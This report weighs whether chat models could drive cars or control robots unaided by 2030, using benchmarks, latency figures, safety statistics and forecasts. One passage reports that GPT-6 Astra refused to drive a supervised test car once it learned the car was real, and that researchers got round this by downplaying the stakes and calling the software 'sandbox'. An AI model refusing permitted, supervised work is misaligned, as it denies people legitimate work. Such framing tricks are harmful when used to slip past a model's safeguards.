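| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 308 m | 322 m |

The two chat models' figures are the median delays that Ramabadran and colleagues measured in the Toyota. They are optimistic, because if someone steps out just after the camera takes a picture, the model cannot react until it gets the next one. To stop within the 35 metres a human driver needs, Astra would have to stay below about 23 km/h.

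The models in the Toyota rarely used overlapping commands to keep control of the car while they generated the next one. Of the 53 commands that followed an earlier one, only five arrived while the earlier one was still running, and four of those came from Astra.

Much faster hardware already exists. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), a new service runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. At that rate, generating 500 tokens of reasoning and a 40-token command takes 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 10 metres. This would be shorter than most people's reaction time if generating tokens were the only delay.

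But a model also has to read its input. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis timed Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips at 981 tokens a second, but a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token input took 5.6 seconds, according to Digital Today. Writing 500 tokens takes half a second at that speed, so the model presumably spent the other five seconds reading the input and reasoning before it answered. A single picture from each of eight cameras would come to about 10,000 tokens.

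Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says that the extra speed does not reduce quality. However, only selected customers had access at first, and a car that relied on a data centre would need an unbroken connection to it.

Using a smaller model also saves time, but it reduces ability. In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a set of older vision-language models 6,650 questions about street scenes. The 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen chose the best driving action 55% of the time, compared with 41% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The gap between large and small models widened in dangerous scenes.

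Diffusion language models draft many tokens at once and refine them together, much as an action expert produces a whole path. This helps most with long reasoning, since a 40-token command already takes only a twentieth of a second on the fastest chips.

Speed alone would not have got GPT-5.6 Sol round the car park, because it kept misreading the same line of cones.

### Spatial sense

Chat models usually identify correctly which of two objects is nearer or further to the left, but they are much worse at estimating how far away either one is. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 93% of the relative position questions correctly but 27% of the distance questions, on which no model scored above 34%.

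*From Sight to Foresight* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar split using video from Waymo cars and wearable cameras. Astra scored 74% on how objects and the camera moved relative to each other, but 14% on current distances and 20% on how far the camera had travelled. The distance scores give partial credit for near misses and none for answers off by half or more, so a score of 14% means most estimates were badly wrong.

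Part of the reason is geometry. A picture shows the direction of an object directly, but its distance has to come from a calculation:

distance = focal length × real height / height in the picture

A pedestrian who appears 30 pixels tall in a picture from a camera with a focal length of 887 pixels is 50 metres away if they are 1.7 metres tall, but only 44 metres away if they are 1.5 metres tall. An error of three pixels in the pedestrian's height in the picture shifts the answer by about another 5 metres.

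A chat model learns from pictures taken with many different cameras, often without information about the focal length. A network trained for one car always gets its images from the same cameras, and lidar measures distance directly. This would explain why camera details helped Astra so much when it controlled a robot arm. They also helped in *Same Space or Not* (2026), where models look for contradictions between views of a scene. On 100 selected questions, better instructions raised GPT-6 Astra Pro's score to 40%, and information about the cameras raised it to 61%.

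*Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can combine several views into one scene. The 18 models received photographs of a room, a table or a street and had to give the position and size of each marked object in metres, and its orientation. One score covered the layout, such as which objects were neighbours and which stood in front, and the other covered the measurements. Astra scored 81% for layout and 59% for measurements. The next best model for measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 42%. Every model did better on layout in all three kinds of scene. That consistency matters more than the size of the gap, because the two scores follow different rules.

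The same researchers then asked four models to write out a path across a room, avoiding the furniture and ending within a metre of a target. The table shows how often two of the models succeeded.

| What the model worked from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 22.5% | 15.6% |
| A map it had made from the photographs | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| A correct map | 97.1% | 85.3% |

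Both models could plan a route well once they knew where things were, but they had trouble locating them. Fable's drone flew into a wall for much the same reason. Driving in traffic would require more than the route-planning test required, because the furniture in the test stayed still and the model never had to follow the path it planned.

Models are also better at recognising an accurate map than at making one. When Wu and colleagues showed Sol and three other models two possible layouts next to the photographs, each model picked the right one at least 95% of the time. But when Sol saw a drawing of its own estimate and had a chance to correct it, its measurements did not improve.

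When the camera moves, a model must also keep track of its own position. In *Lost on Campus*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight mostly small models steer a virtual camera through a reconstructed university campus to a spot shown in a photograph, 5 to 25 metres away. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, came within 2.5 metres of the spot in 36% of attempts but stopped there in only 26%. InternVL3.5, a model with 8 billion parameters, came that close in 30% of attempts and stopped there in 5%. The models often reached the right place and then moved past it, as older models did with the robot dog and the table.

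Short memory may contribute. Berman and colleagues cut the history available to models controlling a simulated arm to the first 10 steps and the last 6 or 12. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. The others evidently relied on the last few steps, which may be enough to move a plate but not to find the way round a building. On *GST-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can keep track of a whole space from video, Gemini 3 Pro scored 43% and people 79%. Models with extra training for robots had the same weakness.

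General-purpose models are catching up on some tests but not others. On measurements in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 29% (GPT-5.5) to 42% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 59% (GPT-6 Astra). On 139 questions in *ROAM-Bench* (2026), Sol got 27 to 42% right, depending on the conditions, and Astra got 75 to 78%. But on *Ropedia Xperience 2*, Astra scored 72% overall, no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that scored 74%. These scores also don't closely predict driving performance. Sol measured scenes better than Grok 4.6 did but made less progress in the Toyota.

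A little specialised training makes models much better at judging distances. Wang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen on about 31,000 questions and answers, and its score on current distances rose from 13% to 57%, four times Astra's. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 74% on spatial perception in street scenes, compared with 47% for GPT-5. In both studies, software generated the training and test answers in the same way, so the small models may have learned some of that software's quirks as well as real distances.

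A chat model's maker could add questions about distance to its general training without turning it into a model trained to drive, because such questions are not recordings of driving. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on up to 50,000 spatial examples, it also improved on all eight general tests. However, its score for measurements rose only from 19% to 27%, and its route planning across a room hardly improved.

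Measuring tools are the other remedy. *SpaceMCP* (2026) connects a small Gemini model to software that returns distances and directions on request. The model scored 88% on absolute distance, while no competing model scored above 53%. Software that works out distances from ordinary video normally contains a trained network, so this setup would usually count as a model with tools.

### Low-level control

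At low speed, a driver has time to correct a car's errors because they grow slowly. At 50 km/h, a two-degree heading error moves the car sideways by about half a metre each second. A lane of ordinary width leaves a little under a metre on each side, so the driver has almost two seconds to correct the error. A car can also brake to a halt and stay upright. Engineers have for decades used formulas that turn a desired path into a steering angle, which is why the Toyota needed no learned controller.

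A standing robot behaves like a pencil balanced on its point. If nothing corrects it, a small tilt grows as

tilt after t seconds = starting tilt × cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(h / g)

Here h is the height of the robot's centre of mass, g is the acceleration of gravity, and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. For a humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres high, τ is 0.27 seconds. A tilt of one degree grows to about 21 degrees after one second, and the robot hits the floor about half a second later. Chat models that issue a command every 2.5 to 5 seconds cannot prevent the fall, however good each command is. In tests by Berman and colleagues, a model took 5 to 15 seconds to answer a prompt with one or two pictures, and often 15 to 60 seconds when it reasoned at length.

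The controller that keeps a robot upright can be small. When Berman and colleagues let chat models train their own controllers, they capped each network at 200,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of any chat model's size.

An engineer can also write a walking controller by hand, and a robot that uses one needs no second learned system to walk. Walking therefore does not rule out an unaided model in principle, but writing the controller can take a lot of work. Figure's balance network replaced more than 100,000 lines of such code.

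Contact is harder to handle with formulas. Whether a tube slides into a rack depends on friction, how far the gripper bends and tiny alignment errors, and the forces can change within milliseconds. Astra did better at such jobs when it received force readings as text, so missing information explains some of its trouble. But it still received those readings only between movements, when a tube might already have jammed.

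### Reliability

The eleven attempts in the Toyota covered about 330 metres of the course, and the safety driver intervened ten times, or once every 33 metres. Astra did better, with one intervention in about 200 metres of driving. But that rate is based on a single event, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from one intervention every 36 metres to one every 8 kilometres.

Showing that a system is safe takes much longer than showing that it is not. If failures happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that

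r is less than about 3 / n

The same rule works for hours or attempts. The table shows how much driving without a single failure it takes to meet different standards.

| Standard | Driving needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most one serious error in ten hours | 30 hours |
| No more injury crashes than people have, by Waymo's benchmark | about 800,000 miles |
| No more deaths than on US roads in 2024, about 1.2 per 100 million miles | about 250 million miles |

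In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the calculation for deaths. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A single death would raise the required distance from 250 million miles to about 395 million. A major change to the software also weakens the evidence, because the earlier miles were driven with different software. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are barely on the scale required.

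People drive about 83 million miles for each death on US roads, which is some four billion times as far as 33 metres. That ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous the chat models were, because an intervention records only a safety driver's judgement that something is about to go wrong. In the car park, that usually meant hitting a plastic cone or a kerb at low speed. A death also requires that someone is in the way, that the car is going fast enough to kill, and that nobody swerves in time. Nobody knows how many interventions correspond to one death, partly because each intervention prevents whatever would have happened next. That number also varies with the road and with how cautious the safety driver is.

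The intervention rate is useful early in a car's development, and the crash rate is useful later. A car that needs rescuing every 33 metres is plainly not ready for a licence test, and an afternoon of driving is enough to find that out. Once a car goes for months without needing help, interventions are too rare and too dependent on judgement to show whether it is safer than a human driver, so the comparison requires crash data over a very large distance.

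Robot arms can be less reliable than cars, because a dropped bowl rarely hurts anyone. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra used in-context learning to move a bowl to a plate in a set of simulated tasks. It succeeded in all 200 attempts, so its true failure rate on those tasks is probably below 1.5%. π0.5, which had been trained on robot data, succeeded in 1% or 20% of attempts, depending on how the tasks were altered. However, Astra took about 13 minutes. A general-purpose model can be very reliable at a simple job when it has unlimited time and nothing else moves.

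Unlike driving networks, chat models can also fail by refusing the job. While Ramabadran and colleagues were developing their test, Astra often refused to drive once it learned that the car was real. Assurances that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake made it refuse sooner. In some conversations, Astra wrote that it was ready and then refused when the operator typed "GO". The researchers eventually solved the problem by saying less about the physical stakes and putting the word "sandbox" in the name of the car's software. Yet in a separate test with a robot arm, Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions. A refusal is harmless while the car is parked, but it would be dangerous if the model were already driving on a motorway.

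### Which parts a general-purpose model could replace

General-purpose models look closest to replacing the parts that interpret a scene or choose the next step, if the answer can arrive a few seconds late. These include the model that gives a robotaxi hints about unusual scenes, the planner that breaks a household job into steps, and perhaps the remote worker who advises a car that can't work out how to proceed. The routes that Astra planned from correct maps support this. The evidence from roads is weaker. GPT-4.1, an older model, identified the weather and light in 93% of Tang and colleagues' street scenes but special factors such as roadworks in only 46%, and such advice matters most at roadworks.

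Measuring distance and position may stop needing a learned component for a different reason. Lidar, wheel sensors, satellite positioning and a compass measure what chat models estimate badly, and none of them is a machine learning system. The chat model would still have to identify which lidar points belong to the cyclist, though it could probably do that now in a still scene.

In traffic, a cyclist will have moved by the time a large language model responds. The networks that track moving objects, predict their paths and plan the car's own path must be fast and accurate at the same time. Faster chips improve only speed, and better spatial training improves only accuracy. A general-purpose model would have to be both fast and accurate to replace these networks, and no published test has yet shown one that is.

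Balance and delicate contact look like the hardest skills for a language model to take over. Even a faster chat model would lack the skill that a small neural network learns through enormous amounts of practice. Hand-written code can replace that network for walking, but nobody has written code that can fit any plug into any socket.

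## Arguments and forecasts for 2030

As of December 2026, no general-purpose model is both fast and accurate enough to drive in traffic, and three to four years remain to develop one. People disagree about whether that is long enough, partly because some extrapolate from AI software, which has lately improved faster than most people forecast, and others from self-driving cars, which arrived years later than their makers promised.

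### Why it might happen

Chat models have become better at controlling cars, drones and robot arms, although nobody appears to have trained them for it. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 22.5%. If general training keeps producing gains like this, a model could become skilled enough to do useful physical work by 2030 without training on robot data.

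The gains have been uneven. Astra did best on tasks that depended on understanding an instruction, but it never got a tube into a rack. Optimists can argue that precision is improving too, since OpenAI's models doubled their score for measuring a scene in three releases. That argument is reasonable for household jobs, where a robot can often try again, but weaker for driving, because even a model that scored 95% on such a test by 2030 could misplace one pedestrian in twenty.

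Faster chips are another reason for optimism, since they can already cut the time for a short reply from several seconds to under one. But Rodney Brooks (2026), who has built robots since the 1980s and founded several robot companies, points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that a leading language model occupies more than a terabyte of memory, which is far too expensive to put in a robot. A car that relied on a model in a data centre instead would lose its driver whenever the connection dropped.

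新智元 expects developers to get around this by distilling the large model's skill into a small model that runs in the car. That could well work, but if the small model learned from the large model's driving, it would be trained for the task on camera images paired with commands. A language model would still be driving without another machine learning system only if the developer had shrunk the whole general-purpose model without focusing on driving.

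AI may also speed up the research itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Four years at that pace would bring as much progress as nearly seven years at the historical rate.

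Faster AI research may help robotics less than software, because testing a gripper takes just as long however quickly its program was written. Simulators avoid some of this delay, and coding agents have already improved policies on real robots by themselves, but those policies were small specialised networks. If an AI could build an excellent driving network in a week, there would be little reason to have it drive the car itself, so faster research helps models with tools more than unaided ones.

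### If chat models learn from driving data

A chat model's developer could add driving and robot recordings to the training data for its main model. A single network would then both write emails and drive. 新智元 quotes a Tesla blogger who expects the difference between driving models and language models to disappear. It also quotes the data scientist Bojan Tunguz, who expects unsupervised driving to arrive as a by-product of general AI.

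Some companies are well placed to try this. Alphabet owns both Gemini and Waymo. Elon Musk's companies have both Grok and Tesla's recordings from nearly 12 billion miles of customers' driving.

The main technical objection is that training a large model on more data does not make it fast. Waymo built EMMA by training Gemini on driving data, but Waymo's co-chief executive still considers such a design inadequate for full autonomy. A developer could respond by attaching a small "action expert" network, as NVIDIA did, and selling the two networks as one model.

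Such a product might satisfy a car buyer, but it would not show that general training is enough. Training the same model with and without the driving recordings and comparing the results could settle that, but only the maker could afford to do it. Outsiders could instead give the model controls that don't appear in any recording, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they mirrored Astra's camera pictures. A model that had only learned to imitate recordings should do much worse with them.

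Whether a model counts as unaided also depends on how much driving data it was trained on. A model trained on trillions of words and fifty hours of driving recordings is closer to unaided than one trained on 80,000 hours of recordings. There is no natural cutoff, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose one.

### Moravec's paradox

The best-known argument on the other side is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Universal Robot*, which he wrote in 1991, describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their reasoning programs in the early 1970s. The programs could reason roughly as well and as fast as first-year college students. But the best robot controllers "took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table" and often failed completely, doing much worse than a six-month-old child.

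Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, are among the hardest skills to reproduce in machines. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* argues that seeing feels easy only because so much of the brain is devoted to it, and that people are bad at arithmetic because their brains did not evolve for it. When a person does arithmetic, tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. If the brain were rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion a second, a million times as many as an early computer.

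This explanation rests on computing power, which has grown enormously. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes about a billion operations a second. He scaled this up by volume to 100 trillion for the whole brain, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2030. Graphics cards that cost a few thousand dollars already reach it, so if computing power had been the only obstacle, the paradox should be nearly over.

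The pattern has weakened but is still there. On RoboDojo, Astra was better than the trained policies at solving an equation and much worse at building a tower. A chat model learns mostly from what people have written down. People rarely write down how hard to squeeze a cup or when to start turning a wheel, and more computing power doesn't supply that information.

### Touch, safety and cost

The missing information is mostly about touch and force. Brooks argues that companies teaching robots to use their hands are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. People can grasp objects they can't see and handle several small objects in one hand, and he had not seen a company building humanoid robots demonstrate either skill. He also argues, with less certainty, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

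Physical Intelligence's robot is a counterexample, because it learned to turn a key using cameras alone. But the company taught it by recording more demonstrations, which an unaided model does not have. Astra is more relevant. It improved when it received force readings as text, which suggests that a general-purpose model can use measurements that were probably rare in its training data. Such readings help with slow jobs, but not when something slips between readings. Driving depends much less on touch, so this argument hardly applies to cars.

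Proving that a system is safe would also take time. About 1,150 cars driving day and night at 25 mph could cover 250 million miles in a year, the distance needed to compare their death rate with that of human drivers, but someone would have to supervise them until regulators allowed otherwise. To carry passengers without a driver by the end of 2030, a company would probably need a capable model by about 2028.

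Frequent updates make this harder, because miles driven by one version are weaker evidence about the next. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of GPT-6 Astra. A company could freeze one version for the road, but it would miss later improvements. Still, the argument limits only what anyone can prove by 2030, not what a model could do, such as pass a licence test, which takes only about 40 minutes.

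Humanoid robots have a safety problem that a better language model would not solve. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. Brooks says that when power was cut to his earlier robots, Baxter and Sawyer, they used current generated by their motors to brake their arms. He thinks something similar may be possible for humanoids, but nobody has invented it yet.

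Cost may be the most practical reason to expect no robotaxi driven by a language model alone. 新智元 calculates that Astra's successful run in the Toyota cost about 500 times as much as the fuel. The run cost about $87 an hour, more than most people earn for driving. Training KE:SAI's small driving network for a day on eight processors would cost perhaps $600 at typical rental prices, about as much as driving 10 kilometres with Astra. The small network has driven only in simulators, but an engineer would still try a specialised network first because it costs so much less.

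The price could fall quickly. Astra wrote only 4,678 of the run's millions of tokens, and most of the rest came from rereading the conversation. Dropping old pictures would avoid much of this rereading, although Astra also used the record of its first attempt to do better on its second. If prices fell tenfold every year, it would take less than three years for the model to cost no more than the fuel.

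But cheaper computing also helps the specialised network. The cost argument therefore concerns whether companies will use an unaided model, not whether such a model could drive. Walford reports that even the researchers behind the Toyota test do not suggest using a chatbot to drive to work. They may keep testing anyway, because the benchmark is worth running even if the product would make no sense.

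### The teenager who learns in tens of hours

A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, often cites this to argue that current AI learns inefficiently. Ramabadran and colleagues make a related comparison, saying that a sixteen-year-old could drive a cone course like theirs in well under a minute.

A teenager needs little practice to learn to drive because they already understand the physical world. This is encouraging for general-purpose models, since it means most of what a driver needs can be learned outside driving. A model with a similar understanding might also need only a little driving practice.

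By age 16, a teenager learning to drive has already spent about 80,000 hours seeing, moving and judging distances, assuming 14 waking hours a day, including many trips as a passenger. Alpamayo-R1 was trained on about the same number of hours of driving. Counting only driving lessons makes people look thousands of times more efficient than the model, but the gap is much smaller when their earlier experience is included. The hours aren't equivalent, since a child chooses where to look and what to touch, and finds out at once what happens.

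The comparison can also be unfair to chat models. Driving lessons are training for the task, so by the strict definition a teenager isn't unaided either. Astra finished the course after about 200 metres of driving in total, and its weights never changed. But the teenager had quick reactions before the first lesson, and practice inside a conversation won't shorten a model's five-second delay.

Passing the test also doesn't make the teenager a safe driver, since new drivers crash considerably more often than experienced ones. Tens of hours of learning gets a person to the level of a licence test, which is below the standard for driverless cars.

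### Dated forecasts

Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 (Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*) and reviews them every year. Many of his dates are "no earlier than" dates, meaning he predicts that something will not happen before then. The table compares his forecasts with those of the AI Futures Project.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
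| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: no earlier than 2028 | Any AI, with remote help allowed |
| Brooks | 2018 | "Dexterous robot hands generally available": no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Any robot |
| Brooks | 2018 | An expensive robot that can get around almost any US home: no earlier than 2030 | Any robot |
| Brooks | 2025 | "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" | Any humanoid |
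| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027" | Any AI, doing AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A 35–65% chance, before 2028, of AI that can automate all white-collar work | Any AI |

None of these forecasts is about a language model working without other machine learning systems. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, and they define a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. Such a system could probably design better robots and train better policies to control them, but it would not have to move a robot's arm itself.

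LeCun has long argued that predicting text will not give a machine a working understanding of the physical world, and that AI should instead learn from video and other sensor data to predict the consequences of its actions. If he is right, other kinds of AI will drive, but language models won't be able to without their help. Astra's results on robot arms are some evidence against the strongest version of this view, but Astra also learned from pictures, so they don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

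People who build robots are often more cautious than their investors. Brooks quotes Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, who said his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that failed because the technology wasn't ready.

Another humanoid company's chief executive predicted robots in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take roughly 13 million robots, and Brooks says no technology has spread nearly that fast. Brooks also has commercial interests, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. But the objection about manufacturing holds regardless, and a better language model would not remove it.

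### How earlier forecasts turned out

No vehicle finished the first DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars held in 2004. A Stanford team finished the following year, and its leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started the Google project that became Waymo. Getting from that race to Waymo's present service took about two decades. Astra's run in the car park may have been a similar first step, although its successors can build on much better computers and a large body of driving research.

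By 2018, many people thought the work on self-driving vehicles was nearly done. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) recalls fears that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors' Cruise started a driverless taxi service in San Francisco, but one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

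Sceptics of self-driving cars felt vindicated too early. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes their reaction when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Waymo kept operating, and its service has grown a great deal since.

Brooks was right that the early promises were unrealistic, but his forecasting record needs careful reading. A forecast that something will happen no earlier than a certain year is wrong only if it happens sooner. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were far too optimistic, yet he expects to count them as not wrong. Some outcomes also depend on wording. In 2018 he predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any start and destination, even within a limited area. Waymo already offers roughly this, but Brooks does not count it as fully driverless because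 remote workers can advise the cars. He has relaxed that rule for his forecast about 50 cities.

In mid-2026 he expected Waymo to grow from five major cities to ten during the year. It now operates in 15. It would have to more than triple that number in a year to reach 50 of the biggest cities before 2028, so his forecast will probably prove correct.

Moravec made a different kind of error. In the early 1970s he thought that an effort on the scale of the Moon landings could build a computer with the power of a human brain in about ten years. By the end of the decade his estimate was about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he expected an affordable machine by 2020 or 2030. His later estimates of computing power (Moravec) were fairly good, but the increase in computing power did not produce robots with human skills.

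Forecasts about AI software have recently erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

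In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their aggressive scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, three years of predicted progress takes four years. That error is small compared with the error in forecasts about robotaxis.

An unaided model's vision and judgement are software and may improve as quickly as other software. Safety testing, approval and manufacturing are more likely to advance at the slower pace seen with cars. Past progress in AI software is therefore a better guide to whether a model will pass a single test by 2030 than to forecasts about millions of driverless cars or household robots, which should be based on the history of cars.

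### How definitions change the answer

The next table gives a judgement for each combination of arrangement and task. The judgements are about what a system could do by the end of 2030, whatever the cost, and assume no long pause in AI development.

| Task | Unaided model | Model with tools | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed course at walking pace | Done once, in two attempts | Done | Done |
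| Licence test | Possible, but less likely than not | Likely | Very likely |
| Public roads, with a human ready to take over | Likely as a slow demonstration | Likely | Done |
| Public roads with nobody at the wheel, at least as safe as people | Very unlikely | Likely only if the tool is a complete driving system | More likely than not |
| Lifting a cup from a bare table | Very likely; Astra already does similar jobs | Done | Done |
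| Cleaning a stranger's kitchen | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |

A supervised demonstration on a public road looks easier for an unaided model than a licence test, because the supervisor can take over as often as necessary. With a supervisor, a model might soon be able to drive on a quiet street at 15 km/h. A licence test allows no intervention and requires the car to keep up with traffic, so the model would have to respond in about a second and judge distances much better than Astra does.

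The answer in the middle column depends on how much of the work the tool does. If a chat model orders a Waymo, the passenger arrives without a human driver, but Waymo's system does the driving. If the chat model writes and trains its own driving network, it deserves more credit, but the car still runs on a second learned system.

The two household tasks differ much as the car park and the open road do. A cup on a bare table stays still while the model computes its next move. A kitchen is harder because it has wet glasses, stuck pans and drawers that jam, and a robot that takes ten minutes over each plate would hardly be useful. Robot training improves speed and handling, but models trained for the task also have trouble in unfamiliar homes, so the forecast even for them is only "possible".

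### Wording for a bet

Two people who agree on every fact in the table could still disagree about who had won a bet on whether "a language model can drive". The forecasting site Metaculus faced a similar problem with a long-running question about the first general AI system, which must, among other things, assemble a model car from instructions. Its rules exclude a collection of specialised systems joined together for the purpose. A bet on driving needs an equally clear rule, such as this one:

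> By 31 December 2030, a general-purpose AI model passes at least eight of ten British practical driving tests in an ordinary car. A qualified examiner marks each test, which takes place in real traffic on a different route that the model has not seen. Anyone can buy access to the same model for general use. No other component trained on data affects the driving. The maker states in writing that it did not train the model on recordings that pair a vehicle's sensor data with driving commands. If a person takes over or gives advice, in the car or remotely, the model fails that test. The organisers publish complete recordings of all ten tests.

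The rule allows hand-written control software, lidar and satellite positioning, but not a learned object detector. Driver monitoring that can't affect the driving may stay on, as it did in the Toyota. Running ten tests reduces the role of luck, because a model that passes half the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing eight or more. Ramabadran and colleagues have released software and recordings that organisers could adapt, though organisers would have to drop the rule allowing up to three attempts on the same course.

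The written statement is the weakest part, because outsiders can't check it. The two sides could add a test with reversed or rescaled controls, or drop the condition and bet only on whether one general-purpose network does everything. The second bet is easier to win, and they should agree on it before any money is paid.

They also need to decide what happens if nobody runs the ten tests. If the answer is then automatically no, the bet is partly about whether anyone will pay for them. A fairer rule would let either side pay for a trial during 2030 and cancel the bet if neither does.

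A test of household work could keep the same conditions on the model and use a robot in five kitchens that are new to both the robot and its developers. In each kitchen, the robot would have one hour to load 20 dirty items into a dishwasher and wipe the worktop, without breaking anything or receiving help. It would pass if it succeeded in at least four of the kitchens.
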